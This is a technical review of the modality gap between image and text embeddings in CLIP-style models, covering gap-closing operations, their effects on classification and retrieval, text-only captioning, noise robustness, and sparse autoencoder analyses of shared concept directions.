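Closing the gap between images and text raises accuracy in some experiments and lowers it in others, although removing the offset would do no harm if it carried no content. Some searches over mixed collections of images and texts hardly work unless the gap is closed. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "closing the gap" for several different operations and because each task compares different scores.

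### Four operations

Sharma and Saxena distinguish four operations. Let $z$ be an embedding of length one, $\mu$ the mean embedding of its modality, and $v$ the modality direction. Sharma and Saxena estimate $v$ as the direction in which the pooled embeddings vary most.

| Operation | Result | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset | $z - (\mu \cdot v)\,v$ | the modality's average position along $v$ |
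| Project out the direction | $z - (z \cdot v)\,v$ | the item's whole coordinate along $v$ |
| Project and rescale | $\dfrac{z - (z \cdot v)\,v}{\sqrt{1-(z \cdot v)^2}}$ | the coordinate, and the length of what remains |
| Mean-centre and rescale | $\dfrac{z - \mu}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}$ | the whole mean, and the item's distance from it |

Subtracting the offset moves all images by one vector and all texts by another, so anyone who knows an item's modality can undo it. Projecting out $v$ also removes the item's own deviation from the average along $v$. The length of the remaining vector still gives partial information about the removed coordinate, because the squares of that length and the coordinate add up to one, but rescaling removes this information. Mean-centring keeps the deviations along $v$ but removes the large part of the mean that images and texts share. Rescaling afterwards discards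 information about how typical each item is.

All four operations close the gap completely in the toy embeddings. The photo of the dog, (0.6, 0.8, 0), becomes (0, 0.8, 0) after either of the first two, (0, 1, 0) after projection with rescaling, and about (0, 0.71, −0.71) after centring. Each time, the caption "a dog" ends up at the same point as the photo. But the cosine between the photos of the dog and the boat, originally 0.36, becomes 0 with projection and −1 with centring.

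The next table gives the average changes that Sharma and Saxena measured in CLIP and SigLIP models, compared with the original embeddings. Accuracy is in percentage points, and the other two measures run from 0 to 1.

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Standard retrieval, mean recall | Mixed search, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Project out the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
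| Project and rescale | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Mean-centre and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The score expansion given earlier explains why the top two rows are almost the same. Removing the offsets from both sides leaves a score of $x_\perp \cdot y_\perp + r_x r_y$, where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the deviations along $v$. Projection leaves only $x_\perp \cdot y_\perp$. With deviations of about 0.04, the product $r_x r_y$ is typically below 0.002, so dropping it can reorder only near ties.

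### Classifying images by class name

In *zero-shot classification*, the model embeds each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and assigns an image to the class with the highest cosine. Write $t_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$, and $\bar\beta_I$ for the images' average coordinate along $v$. Subtracting the offset from the image changes the score to

$$(x - \bar\beta_I v)\cdot t_c = x \cdot t_c - \bar\beta_I\,(t_c \cdot v)$$

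The last term depends on the class but not on the image, so the operation gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty. Subtracting an offset from the class-name embeddings alone would not favor any class, because it shifts all of an image's scores equally.

Sharma and Saxena tested this on five datasets with three encoders. The subtraction changed 27.07% of predictions, but average accuracy fell only from 60.71% to 58.65%. Of all predictions, 7.82% went from right to wrong, 5.76% went from wrong to right, and 13.49% moved from one wrong class to another.

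Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, examine which classes gain from such a correction. They shift images and texts towards each other along the gap vector $g$, by an amount $\alpha$:

$$(x - \alpha g)\cdot(t_c + \alpha g) = x \cdot t_c + \alpha\, x \cdot g - \alpha\, g \cdot t_c - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

For a given image, only the term $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_c$ differs between classes, so the class names furthest from the images along the gap gain the most. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the image and text means coincide before rescaling, so what Sato and colleagues call over-correction is closing the gap in full. CLIP's gap is 0.82, so the class bonus at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.41 times the class name's coordinate along the gap direction, close to the factor of about 0.39 in Sharma and Saxena's subtraction.

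Across ten datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32, mild correction often helped, but stronger correction concentrated predictions on a few classes. Sato and colleagues call this *prediction-level hubness*. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the size of a class's bonus had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to that class, and 0.78 with the number of previously correct predictions that switched to it. In the settings with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong and 5,238 from wrong to right. On average, 67% of the new errors in a dataset went to five classes.

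To test whether the bonus causes the concentration rather than only correlating with it, Sato and colleagues subtracted the calculated bonus from the scores at $\alpha = 0.5$. Predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and part of the lost accuracy returned on most of them. The text's coordinate along the gap therefore seems to have kept the class scores balanced. Training produced that coordinate together with all the others, and deleting it upsets the balance even if it carries little information about what an image shows.

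The evidence for other kinds of correction is weaker. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap by training the model further, mostly kept or improved accuracy. Accuracy still tended to be lower when predictions were more concentrated, but further training changes much besides the gap. Concentration is also not always a fault, since on Caltech101, an object dataset with very uneven class sizes, CLIPRefine's predictions became slightly more concentrated as accuracy rose from 85.70% to 87.09%.

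Mean-centring raised accuracy in Sharma and Saxena's tests, but subtracting the offset lowered it. This may be because centring removes the entire query-independent term $m_I \cdot t_c$, while subtracting the offset removes only the part of that term along $v$. If that part and the rest of the term partly cancel, removing only that part is worse than removing both. Neither paper tests this explanation. Sato and colleagues found that centring raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

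The first experiments of this kind gave equally mixed results. Liang and colleagues varied the gap of CLIP ViT-B/16 on five classification tasks and reported the best setting for each. Accuracy was highest with a larger gap on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 (up from 90.13% to 90.81%) and with a smaller one on the satellite images of EuroSAT (up from 54.10% to 56.45%). The gains on the other three tasks were between 0.07 and 0.79 points. Picking the best of several gaps for each dataset will almost always produce some improvement, so gains this small are poor evidence that the trained gap is the wrong size.

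They also tested how often CLIP assigned offensive labels to faces in FairFace, a set of 10,954 photographs. The possible labels covered race and gender, but also included three crime-related labels, such as "thief", and four non-human labels. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of photographs given an offensive label in all seven racial groups. For example, the share fell from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces and from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces. Accuracy fell by only 0.0008.

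The class bonus could explain this result. If widening the gap lowers the scores of the crime-related labels by the same amount for every photograph, the model will assign them less often in every group without having learned anything about faces. Liang and colleagues' other settings fit this explanation, since too small a gap led to more crime-related labels and too large a gap led to more non-human ones. The improvement may therefore depend on which labels the test included.

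### Searching one modality with the other

Standard retrieval ranks only captions for an image, or only images for a caption. Sharma and Saxena measure it by mean recall, which averages the success rates within the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results. Projection with rescaling lowered mean recall from 0.851 to 0.707 across 16 configurations. Projection without rescaling lowered it by about half as much, so deleting the coordinate and rescaling the remainder each cause about half of the drop.

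Suppose an image has a coordinate of 0.40 along $v$, its right caption has −0.40, and a wrong caption has −0.48. If we ignore $v$, the image's cosine is 0.56 with the right caption and 0.58 with the wrong one.

| Score | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.274 |
| After projection | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| After projection and rescaling | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| After a correction for length | 0.446 | 0.413 |

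The right caption originally scores 0.036 higher than the wrong one. It lies closer to the images along $v$, which accounts for 0.032 of that margin, and projection removes this part. The right caption still scores slightly higher because what remains of its embedding is longer (0.917 against 0.877). Rescaling both remainders to the same length puts the wrong caption ahead.

The last row shows a repair that Sharma and Saxena propose. They multiply the cosine between the remainders by a power of the candidate's original remainder length:

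$$S_\gamma = \cos(q_\perp, c_\perp)\,\lVert c_\perp\rVert^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 1 + \frac{|\bar\beta_I|}{|\bar\beta_T|\,\kappa}$$

This formula is for image-to-text search, where $q$ is the query, $c$ is the candidate, and $\kappa$ is the average cosine between the remainders of matched pairs. An exponent of 0 gives the rescaled score, and an exponent of 1 ranks candidates as plain projection does. The extra fraction compensates for the deleted coordinate, because a caption closer to the images along $v$ also has a longer remainder, and that length can replace the advantage lost in the deletion. The earlier CLIP averages imply an exponent of about 2.6, the value used in the example.

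With this exponent, mean recall rose to 0.844, recovering 95.4% of the loss. Using a single exponent for all configurations gave 0.841, so adjusting it to each model and dataset with the formula added little. The formula was still accurate about which configurations needed more correction, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between predicted and fitted exponents. The experiment explains the loss but doesn't justify projecting, since the corrected recall was still slightly below the original 0.851.

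### Searching a mixed collection

The modality direction does much more harm when images and texts are ranked in one list. Suppose someone searches with the text "a dog", embedded at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), in an index that holds the toy photos, the caption "a boat", and a new caption, "a dog on a boat", at (−0.6, 0.57, 0.57).

| Item in the index | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|
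| caption "a dog on a boat" | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| caption "a boat" | 0.36 | 0 |
| photo of a dog | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| photo of a boat | −0.36 | 0 |

The first entries add 0.36 to every text's score and subtract 0.36 from every photo's. This difference of 0.72 puts "a boat" above the photo of the dog. Projection removes the difference, and the dog photo moves from third place to first. A search over photos alone would have ranked the dog photo first even without projection, because both photos have the same penalty.

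NDCG@10, the usual measure for such searches, counts relevant items in the top ten and weights higher ranks more heavily. If the photo of the dog is the only relevant item, the score is $1/\log_2(3+1) = 0.5$ when the photo ranks third and 1 when it ranks first. In a real index, thousands of texts may rank above the photo, and the score is then 0.

Sharma and Saxena mixed images and captions from Flickr30k or MSCOCO in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, and searched the mixtures with both images and texts. Projecting out the modality direction raised NDCG@10, averaged over 48 conditions, from 0.0002 to 0.2160. Projecting out a random direction left it at 0.0002, and projecting out the second principal component raised it only to 0.0013, so the improvement is specific to the modality direction. Mean-centring gave a higher score than projecting out the modality direction, at 0.2417.

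The original score is so close to zero partly because the test counts only the query's partner in the other modality as relevant. A photo of a dog that retrieves ten other photos of dogs therefore scores zero. A second test, MixBench, uses text queries and includes documents that contain an image, a text, or both. There the gap still lowers search quality considerably, but not to near zero. The original embeddings scored 0.4543, compared with 0.6612 after projection and 0.6892 after centring.

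*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already identified this problem and proposed GR-CLIP, which subtracts each modality's mean from its embeddings. Li and colleagues report that this substantially improves retrieval and argue that the gap also interferes with combining an image and a text into one document embedding.

Centring seems to be the better choice for a mixed index, particularly if people also use the same embeddings for standard retrieval, where it lowers mean recall by 0.014, compared with 0.071 for projection. Projection preserves the order within each modality better. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.896, against 0.796 for centring. Neither operation entirely removes the preference for one modality, as expected given the structure that remains after the means match.

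### Training on text and testing on images

Some methods depend on image and text embeddings being interchangeable. For example, one can train an image captioner without images by teaching a language model to reconstruct captions from their CLIP text embeddings, then give it image embeddings at test time. The gap is a problem here because the language model has never received inputs from the region where image embeddings lie.

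Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this with C³, short for "connect, collapse, corrupt". They start with a model such as CLIP that connects the modalities, then subtract each modality's mean from its embeddings. During training, they also add random noise to the text embeddings so that the language model learns to produce the right caption from any nearby embedding. They tested each combination of these steps with CLIP ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 on MSCOCO. They report several measures, including CIDEr, which compares a generated caption's phrases with those in human captions and gives more weight to distinctive ones.

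| Treatment of the embeddings | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0 |
| Mean-centring | 25.2 |
| Noise | 87.6 |
| Mean-centring and noise | 93.3 |

Noise alone raised the score by 74.6 points and centring alone by 12.2. Once the model had trained with noise, centring added only 5.7 points. The constant offset is therefore a small part of the problem for this captioner. The distances reported earlier fit this. Subtracting the gap vector would reduce the distance between a typical photo and its caption from 1.18 to 0.84, so a language model trained on exact text embeddings would still receive unfamiliar inputs.

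The offset may still be geometrically large. The experiment measures how well a trained language model handles displaced inputs, and noise makes the model less sensitive to displacement in general, including the constant part. The relative benefit of centring and noise also depends on the task. In the reverse experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on image embeddings and gave it text embeddings. They measured the results by FID, a statistical distance from real images, so lower is better. Centring alone reduced FID from 29.8 to 21.7, noise alone to 19.8, and both to 19.6. For video captions with ImageBind embeddings, centring and noise helped about equally. The share of generated words that matched human captions was 16.7% with neither, 25.1% with centring, 25.2% with noise and 31.4% with both.

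In a more recent captioner, centring matters far more than noise. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, use SigLIP2 embeddings to find similar captions in a store of about 16 million, and give GPT-2 both these captions and the embeddings. During training, they move each text embedding onto the image distribution one coordinate at a time:

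$$t' = (t - \mu_T)\,\frac{\sigma_I}{\sigma_T} + \mu_I$$

Here $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the coordinate's means over images and texts, and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_T$ are its standard deviations. Matching the means raised CIDEr from 79.3 to 102.2, and matching the standard deviations as well raised it to 103.4. Adding the best amount of noise to the language model's input raised CIDEr by only 1.5 points.

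Fonseca and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to better retrieval. This is plausible because the model scored 101.6 with the retrieved captions alone and 76.6 with the embeddings alone. Their training method may also explain why noise has so little effect. The language model learns to produce the most similar caption from the store instead of the original one, so it learns to give the same output for a range of nearby inputs.

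In *TextME*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to images, video, audio, 3D shapes, X-rays and molecules. For each existing dual encoder, they train a small network on 100,000 text descriptions to map centred text embeddings into a language model's embedding space. At test time, they feed the network centred embeddings of the other modality. The only non-text data they need are about 5,000 samples to estimate the mean, and these don't have to be paired with text.

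On average, the result kept 89.2% of the original encoders' performance in classification but only 65.3% in retrieval. Hong and colleagues argue that this is because classification only requires the categories to stay apart, while retrieval depends on small differences between individual items. Centring leaves errors that vary from item to item, so retrieval should suffer more. The drop in performance also includes any loss from the new network's translation, so it doesn't measure these errors directly.

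### Robustness to noise

Chowers and colleagues argue that the gap is a defect even when closing it leaves every search result unchanged, because it makes those results more fragile. They define robustness as the probability that a query keeps the same nearest neighbour after random noise is added to the candidates. If noise $e$ moves a caption $t$, its squared distance from an image $q$ becomes

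$$\lVert q - (t+e)\rVert^2 = \lVert q - t\rVert^2 - 2\,(q-t)\cdot e + \lVert e\rVert^2$$

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, the middle term has a typical size of $2\sigma\lVert q-t\rVert$, so noise changes the distances more when the image is further from the captions. Closing a gap that is orthogonal to all differences between captions doesn't change which caption is closer, or by how much, but it does reduce the effect of the noise. In CLIP, shortening the typical distance between an image and its caption from 1.18 to 0.84 would reduce the middle term's typical size by 29%.

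The improvement in robustness depends on ranking by Euclidean distance. Under a dot product, shifting all captions by the same vector never changes their order, with or without noise, so robustness stays the same. Euclidean distance and the dot product give the same ranking for vectors of length one, but the shifted captions no longer have that length.

Chowers and colleagues shifted the caption embeddings along the part of the gap vector perpendicular to the captions' variation. As the gap closed, robustness to Gaussian noise rose steadily in both zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also helped when they rounded the embeddings to a limited number of values, which can save storage. They spread these values from −3 to 3, although a typical entry of a 512-dimensional unit vector has a magnitude of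 only about 0.04. This makes the rounding much coarser than necessary, so the benefit may be smaller with a better-chosen range.

Rephrased text is a more realistic disturbance. Changing the wording around class names can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Rephrasing violates the theorem's assumptions because it shifts embeddings in a consistent direction and almost entirely within the space where texts vary. Accuracy on rephrased answers still improved when the gap closed, but because the theorem doesn't explain this improvement, the improvement is less certain to carry over to other models and tasks.

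### Why a smaller gap does not predict better performance

A prediction depends on the difference between two scores, while the gap is a distance between two averages. Sato and colleagues state the condition for an error exactly. Suppose the right class leads another by a margin $\Delta$, and a correction raises their scores by $\delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\delta_{\text{other}}$. The prediction becomes wrong when

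$$\delta_{\text{other}} - \delta_{\text{right}} > \Delta$$

If the correct class scores 0.02 higher than a wrong one, raising both scores by 0.3 leaves the prediction unchanged, but raising only the wrong one by 0.03 causes an error. We can't distinguish these cases by the distance between the image and text means, because a shift that closes the whole gap can either leave every ranking unchanged or favour a few class names.

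Reducing the gap by the same amount can also have very different results. Projection lowered classification accuracy by 2.13 points without rescaling and by 9.14 points with it, although both versions remove the same coordinate. Chowers and colleagues moved the text embeddings of several models along the full gap vector. Some models classified ImageNet photographs best when the gap was slightly larger than it was after training, and some were best at finding MSCOCO captions with the original gap.

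More detailed geometric information improves the prediction, but only to a limited extent. Before looking at the results, Sharma and Saxena used their analysis to predict how the operations would affect a CLIP-type model with a different image network, ConvNeXt. They correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 10 of 12 cases. However, they ranked all the operations correctly for only one of three tasks, and only one of seven measured effects fell within the predicted range.

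## Whether images and text use the same concept directions

A model could encode "dog" along the same direction in photographs and captions, and add an offset for modality. It could also use one direction for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in text, with enough overlap between them for matching to work. The cosine similarity between a photo and its caption can be the same in both cases, so it can't show which arrangement a model uses. Researchers have tried to find out by using sparse autoencoders to break embeddings into individual concepts, but have reached conflicting results.

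### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an embedding $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from its learned dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

Each direction $d_k$ is an *atom*, and the weights $z_k$ form the embedding's *code*. Almost all the weights are zero. A dictionary for CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings might have 4,096 atoms, with about 20 active in any one embedding. Usually, a small network computes the code by multiplying the embedding by a matrix, adding a bias and keeping only the largest results. Training adjusts the network and the atoms to reduce the squared reconstruction error. People interpret an atom by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

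This objective doesn't distinguish images from texts, so an SAE trained on both is free to share atoms between them or not. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, describe the outcome with two quantities. The *energy* of an atom is its average activation over a dataset. Its *modality score* is the share of that energy that comes from images:

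$$\mu_k = \frac{E_k^{\text{image}}}{E_k^{\text{image}} + E_k^{\text{text}}}$$

A *unimodal* atom has a score near 0 (text only) or 1 (images only), and a *bimodal* atom is active for both. Dhimoïla and colleagues define energy as the average *squared* activation, which pushes scores towards the extremes. An atom with average activations of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.75 by the original definition. If it is always active at those levels, it scores 0.9 by theirs. They also use a lenient range for bimodal atoms, from 0.05 to 0.95, so one modality can have up to 19 times the energy of the other.

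### Dictionaries that separate by modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on MSCOCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and the autoregressive model AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input. In all four models, the modality scores clustered at 0 and 1. Some atoms scored near 0.5, but almost all of the weight used to rebuild the embeddings was on atoms active for only one modality.

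To find out whether the atoms were accidents of training, they trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, starting from different random weights. They then paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averaged the similarities. This average, called *stability*, was only 0.16. That is hardly better than chance if they used SigLIP2's base version, which has 768 dimensions, because two sets of 4,096 random directions would score up to about 0.13.

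However, 512 of the atoms had about 99% of the energy, and the 512 most used atoms had a stability of 0.92. These common atoms represented things like "red" or "two women", while rarer ones represented yaks or Valentine's hearts. A rare atom can therefore be meaningful even if it wouldn't appear in another training run. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the mix of training embeddings from five images per text to five texts per image, the number of atoms for each modality changed, but the most energetic atoms remained similar. The number of image-only atoms therefore depends partly on the training mix, so it can't be used to count the model's visual concepts.

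Many unimodal atoms do not point along the modality direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected the embeddings onto each atom and tested how well the projections separated images from texts. For a substantial share of atoms, the separation was close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute this to the encoder's cut-off. In the toy embeddings, an atom along (0.1, 0.995, 0) points almost entirely in the "dog" direction and is almost perpendicular to the modality axis. The photo of the dog projects to 0.86 on this atom and the caption "a dog" to 0.74, so with a cut-off of 0.8 the atom is active only for the photo.

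Low accuracy in the classifier test doesn't show that an atom encodes something the modalities share, because Sharma and Saxena found that random directions also classify modality at chance level. An atom can also classify modality accurately without mainly encoding it. For example, CLIP's image and text means are 0.82 apart, so they are 0.16 apart along an atom whose cosine with the gap direction is only 0.2. If each modality's embeddings have a standard deviation of about 0.04 along that atom, it would classify about 98% of them correctly.

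If images and texts mostly use different atoms, their similarity must come from pairs of different atoms that point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with the *bridge score*. For an image code $z$ and the code $w$ of its caption, the score of atoms $i$ and $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i w_j]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The bridge score is high if image atom $i$ is often active for an image when text atom $j$ is active for its caption, and the two atoms point in similar directions. An image atom for surfboards, for example, has high scores with a group of related text atoms. Expanding the dot product of the two weighted sums shows that the scores of all atom pairs add up to the average dot product of the rebuilt matched pairs, so each score is one atom pair's share of that similarity. The scores don't take into account the similarity of *mismatched* pairs, so two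 atoms that are active for every image and every text could have a high bridge score without helping to match images with their captions.

### Why sparsity can split a shared concept

An SAE can produce separate atoms for images and text even if the model uses the same concept directions for both. The following calculation illustrates this with the toy embeddings, in which images and text share concept directions by construction, and an SAE with non-negative weights and no bias.

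| | Shared dictionary | Split dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | image offset (1, 0, 0), text offset (−1, 0, 0), dog (0, 1, 0), boat (0, 0, 1) | dog in images (0.6, 0.8, 0), dog in text (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the same for boats |
| Photo of the dog | 0.6 × image offset + 0.8 × dog | 1 × dog in images |
| Active atoms per embedding | 2 | 1 |
| Atoms needed for 1,000 concepts | 1,002 | 2,000 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every embedding exactly. The split dictionary needs almost twice as many atoms for 1,000 concepts, but it uses one fewer active atom per embedding because each atom includes its modality's offset. SAE training limits the number of active atoms but does not penalize a larger dictionary. With only one active atom, the split dictionary still has no error, while the shared one has a squared error of at least 0.36.

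The bridge scores also differ between the two dictionaries, so they depend on the dictionary as well as on the embeddings. The dog photo and its caption have a cosine of 0.28. In the split dictionary, this entire value comes from the pair "dog in images" and "dog in text". In the shared dictionary, the dog atom contributes 0.64 and the two offsets contribute −0.36.

Splitting saves less when an embedding contains several concepts. A photo of a dog on a boat is at (0.6, 0.57, 0.57). Adding the dog and boat image atoms, each at 0.71, gives the right content but makes the offset too large, at 0.85 instead of 0.6. To correct this, each atom would have to include less of the offset, which would then be too little for photos with one concept. Saving one active atom also matters less when 20 are allowed.

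Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a related result about this trade-off. Suppose a split dictionary rebuilds $n$ matched pairs with at most $K$ active atoms per embedding, and every pair has a cosine above some positive value. Then there is a dictionary with $n$ more atoms and at most $K+1$ active atoms per embedding in which the codes of every matched pair overlap. The limit on active atoms rises by one, as in the toy example. But $n$ is the number of pairs, not concepts, so for a million pairs the theorem allows a million extra atoms. It therefore shows that a split is avoidable, but not that a compact shared dictionary exists.

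Whether concepts are split into separate image and text atoms affects estimates of *superposition*, the packing of more features than dimensions into a space by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions suggests eight features per dimension, but if every concept has both an image atom and a text atom, there are only half as many concepts. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size before training. Even the base version of SigLIP2 has more than 512 dimensions, so the 512 atoms that carry 99% of the energy don't require superposition. The case for superposition in this model rests on the rare atoms, which are also the ones that change from run to run.

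### Favouring atoms that both modalities use

Since different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings, choosing between them requires an additional assumption. Dhimoïla and colleagues propose the *iso-energy assumption*, that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_k^2]$$

Captions that leave things out would violate this. If half the captions of beach photos don't mention the beach, a beach atom could have twice as much energy in images as in text, although it represents the same thing in both. Its modality score would be 0.67, well within the lenient range for bimodal atoms.

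Their training method adds an alignment penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\!\big(z^{(i)}_{\text{image}},\, z^{(i)}_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here $b$ is the number of matched pairs in a batch, and $\beta$ is about $10^{-4}$. The loss is lower when an image and its caption activate the same atoms. Equal energy in images and captions is not enough to lower it, because an atom active for half of all images and an unrelated half of all captions would have equal energies without raising the cosines. The SAE uses *matching pursuit*, which selects the atom closest to the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps.

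To test the penalty, Dhimoïla and colleagues generated artificial embeddings from known atoms, with similarities like those in CLIP. They scored each SAE by the average cosine between the activations of its learned atoms and those of the true atoms. When each concept had almost the same direction in both modalities, with a cosine of 0.999, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52, which is still far from full recovery. When the directions differed, with a cosine just 0.1 above that of matched pairs, the scores were 0.83 and 0.81, so the penalty didn't create false shared atoms. Every SAE explained at least 99% of the variance, so the ordinary one could rebuild the data almost perfectly even when its atoms were largely wrong. The test covered only these two cases.

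They then trained both kinds of SAE on a million LAION pairs for each of six models, including two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The *alignment ratio* in the table is the total bridge score of atom pairs with at least one bimodal atom, divided by the total for pairs of two unimodal atoms. The last column gives the loss in recall after deleting all unimodal atoms. Recall is the share of items whose partner ranks first among 256 candidates. Each cell lists the ordinary SAE's result first and the aligned SAE's second.

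| Model | Variance explained | Alignment ratio | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859, 0.837 | 0.33, 4.23 | 0.224, 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793, 0.787 | 1.57, 4.09 | 0.039, 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754, 0.742 | 4.07, 16.02 | 0.037, 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755, 0.747 | 8.74, 16.58 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788, 0.784 | 1.37, 2.18 | 0.023, 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884, 0.885 | 0.71, 1.48 | 0.007, −0.006 |

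Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that bimodal atoms carry the entire alignment between images and text, but the table supports a more moderate claim. They describe the rise in the alignment ratio as more than tenfold across models, but only CLIP ViT-B/32 shows a rise that large. The other ratios rise by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. If all contributions are positive, a ratio of 1.48 means that about 40% of SigLIP2's total bridge score still comes from pairs of unimodal atoms. The penalty also directly rewards images and captions for activating the same atoms, so some of the rise in the ratio follows from the training objective itself. The recall figures are better evidence because they show whether the bimodal atoms alone can still match the right pairs. In five of the six models, all except CLIP ViT-B/32, the bimodal atoms of the aligned SAE do this almost as well as the full dictionary.

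The unimodal atoms with the most energy were near-copies of one another. Among the text-only ones in the plotted example, the average cosine was 0.96. No two were ever active together, and one was active in 46% of all embeddings, or about 92% of the texts, since half of the embeddings are texts. These atoms are therefore slight variants of one constant direction per modality, as in the additive model. This is expected because the SAE's encoder has no bias term that could represent the constant. Most of the other atoms were bimodal, had moderate energy, and represented colours, objects or actions.

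Deleting the unimodal atoms reduced the distance between CLIP's image and text means on MSCOCO to 0.15, less than half the distance left after subtracting the LAION means. But deletion lowered MSCOCO recall in every model, by 0.03 to 0.10, while subtracting the means raised it by 0.004 on average. Deletion raised ImageNet classification accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 for subtracting the means.

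They also used the bimodal atoms to edit embeddings, for example by adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby photo to search for a sapphire. When they added the whole text embedding, the neighbour-based gap score distinguished SigLIP2's edited vectors from real image embeddings 99% of the time, compared with 61% when they added only its bimodal atoms. Recall in a search for clothes improved only slightly, from 0.787 to 0.798.

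Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on $\beta$. In CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect when $\beta$ was below $10^{-4}$ and produced useless atoms that were always active when $\beta$ was above $10^{-3}$. They also tested rebuilt embeddings rather than the originals, and rebuilding alone reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's recall on MSCOCO from 0.71 to 0.53 and its ImageNet accuracy from 60% to 35%. Any shared or modality-specific information lost in that step is missing from the comparison.

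### Different directions for the same concept

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that a concept shared by images and text has the same direction in both. They trained one SAE on MSCOCO images and another on the captions, so neither dictionary had to represent both modalities. They then correlated the activations of every image atom with those of every text atom over matched image-caption pairs, and treated a high correlation as a sign that two atoms represent the same concept.

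In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, image and text atoms with higher correlations tended to point in more similar directions. But even among pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the cosines didn't cluster near 1. In CLIP, the image and text atoms for "baseball" had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58, while those for "policeman" had a cosine of 0.50. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern, which Lee and colleagues call *cross-modal feature heterogeneity*.

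The SAEs could cause some of the difference. Two dictionaries trained on identical data also differ, although the stability of 0.92 that Papadimitriou and colleagues report suggests the effect is small for common atoms. The atoms could also include part of the modality offset. In the toy example, "dog in images" and "dog in text" have a cosine of only 0.28, though the dog direction is identical in both. For offsets alone to lower the cosine to 0.58, they would have to point in opposite directions and make up about 21% of each atom's squared length. Lee and colleagues' SAEs have bias terms that could absorb each modality's mean, but the training objective doesn't require this.

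The cause of the difference between image and text directions affects how much of the embedding space it uses. If the two directions differ along the modality direction for every concept, one extra dimension is enough for all concepts. If each concept has its own difference, the model may need up to one extra direction per concept, and there would be considerably more superposition. Comparing the differences between paired atoms across many concepts would distinguish these cases.

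Lee and colleagues also prove that if matched pairs have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept has a different direction in each modality. The proof assumes that an image and its caption have exactly the same code. Real captions omit much of what an image shows, which lowers the cosine even if all the concept directions are shared. A constant offset between the modalities would also satisfy the theorem, because it can be treated as a single "concept" that is always active and has a different direction in each modality.

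Their theory is more informative about SAEs. When codes are very sparse and the dictionary is large enough, reconstruction error is lowest when a concept's image and text directions have separate atoms, however similar the directions are. If the two directions have a cosine $\rho$, the best single atom lies halfway between them and misses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, which is a quarter when $\rho = 0.5$. Forcing images and texts to share atoms therefore worsens reconstruction whenever their directions differ.

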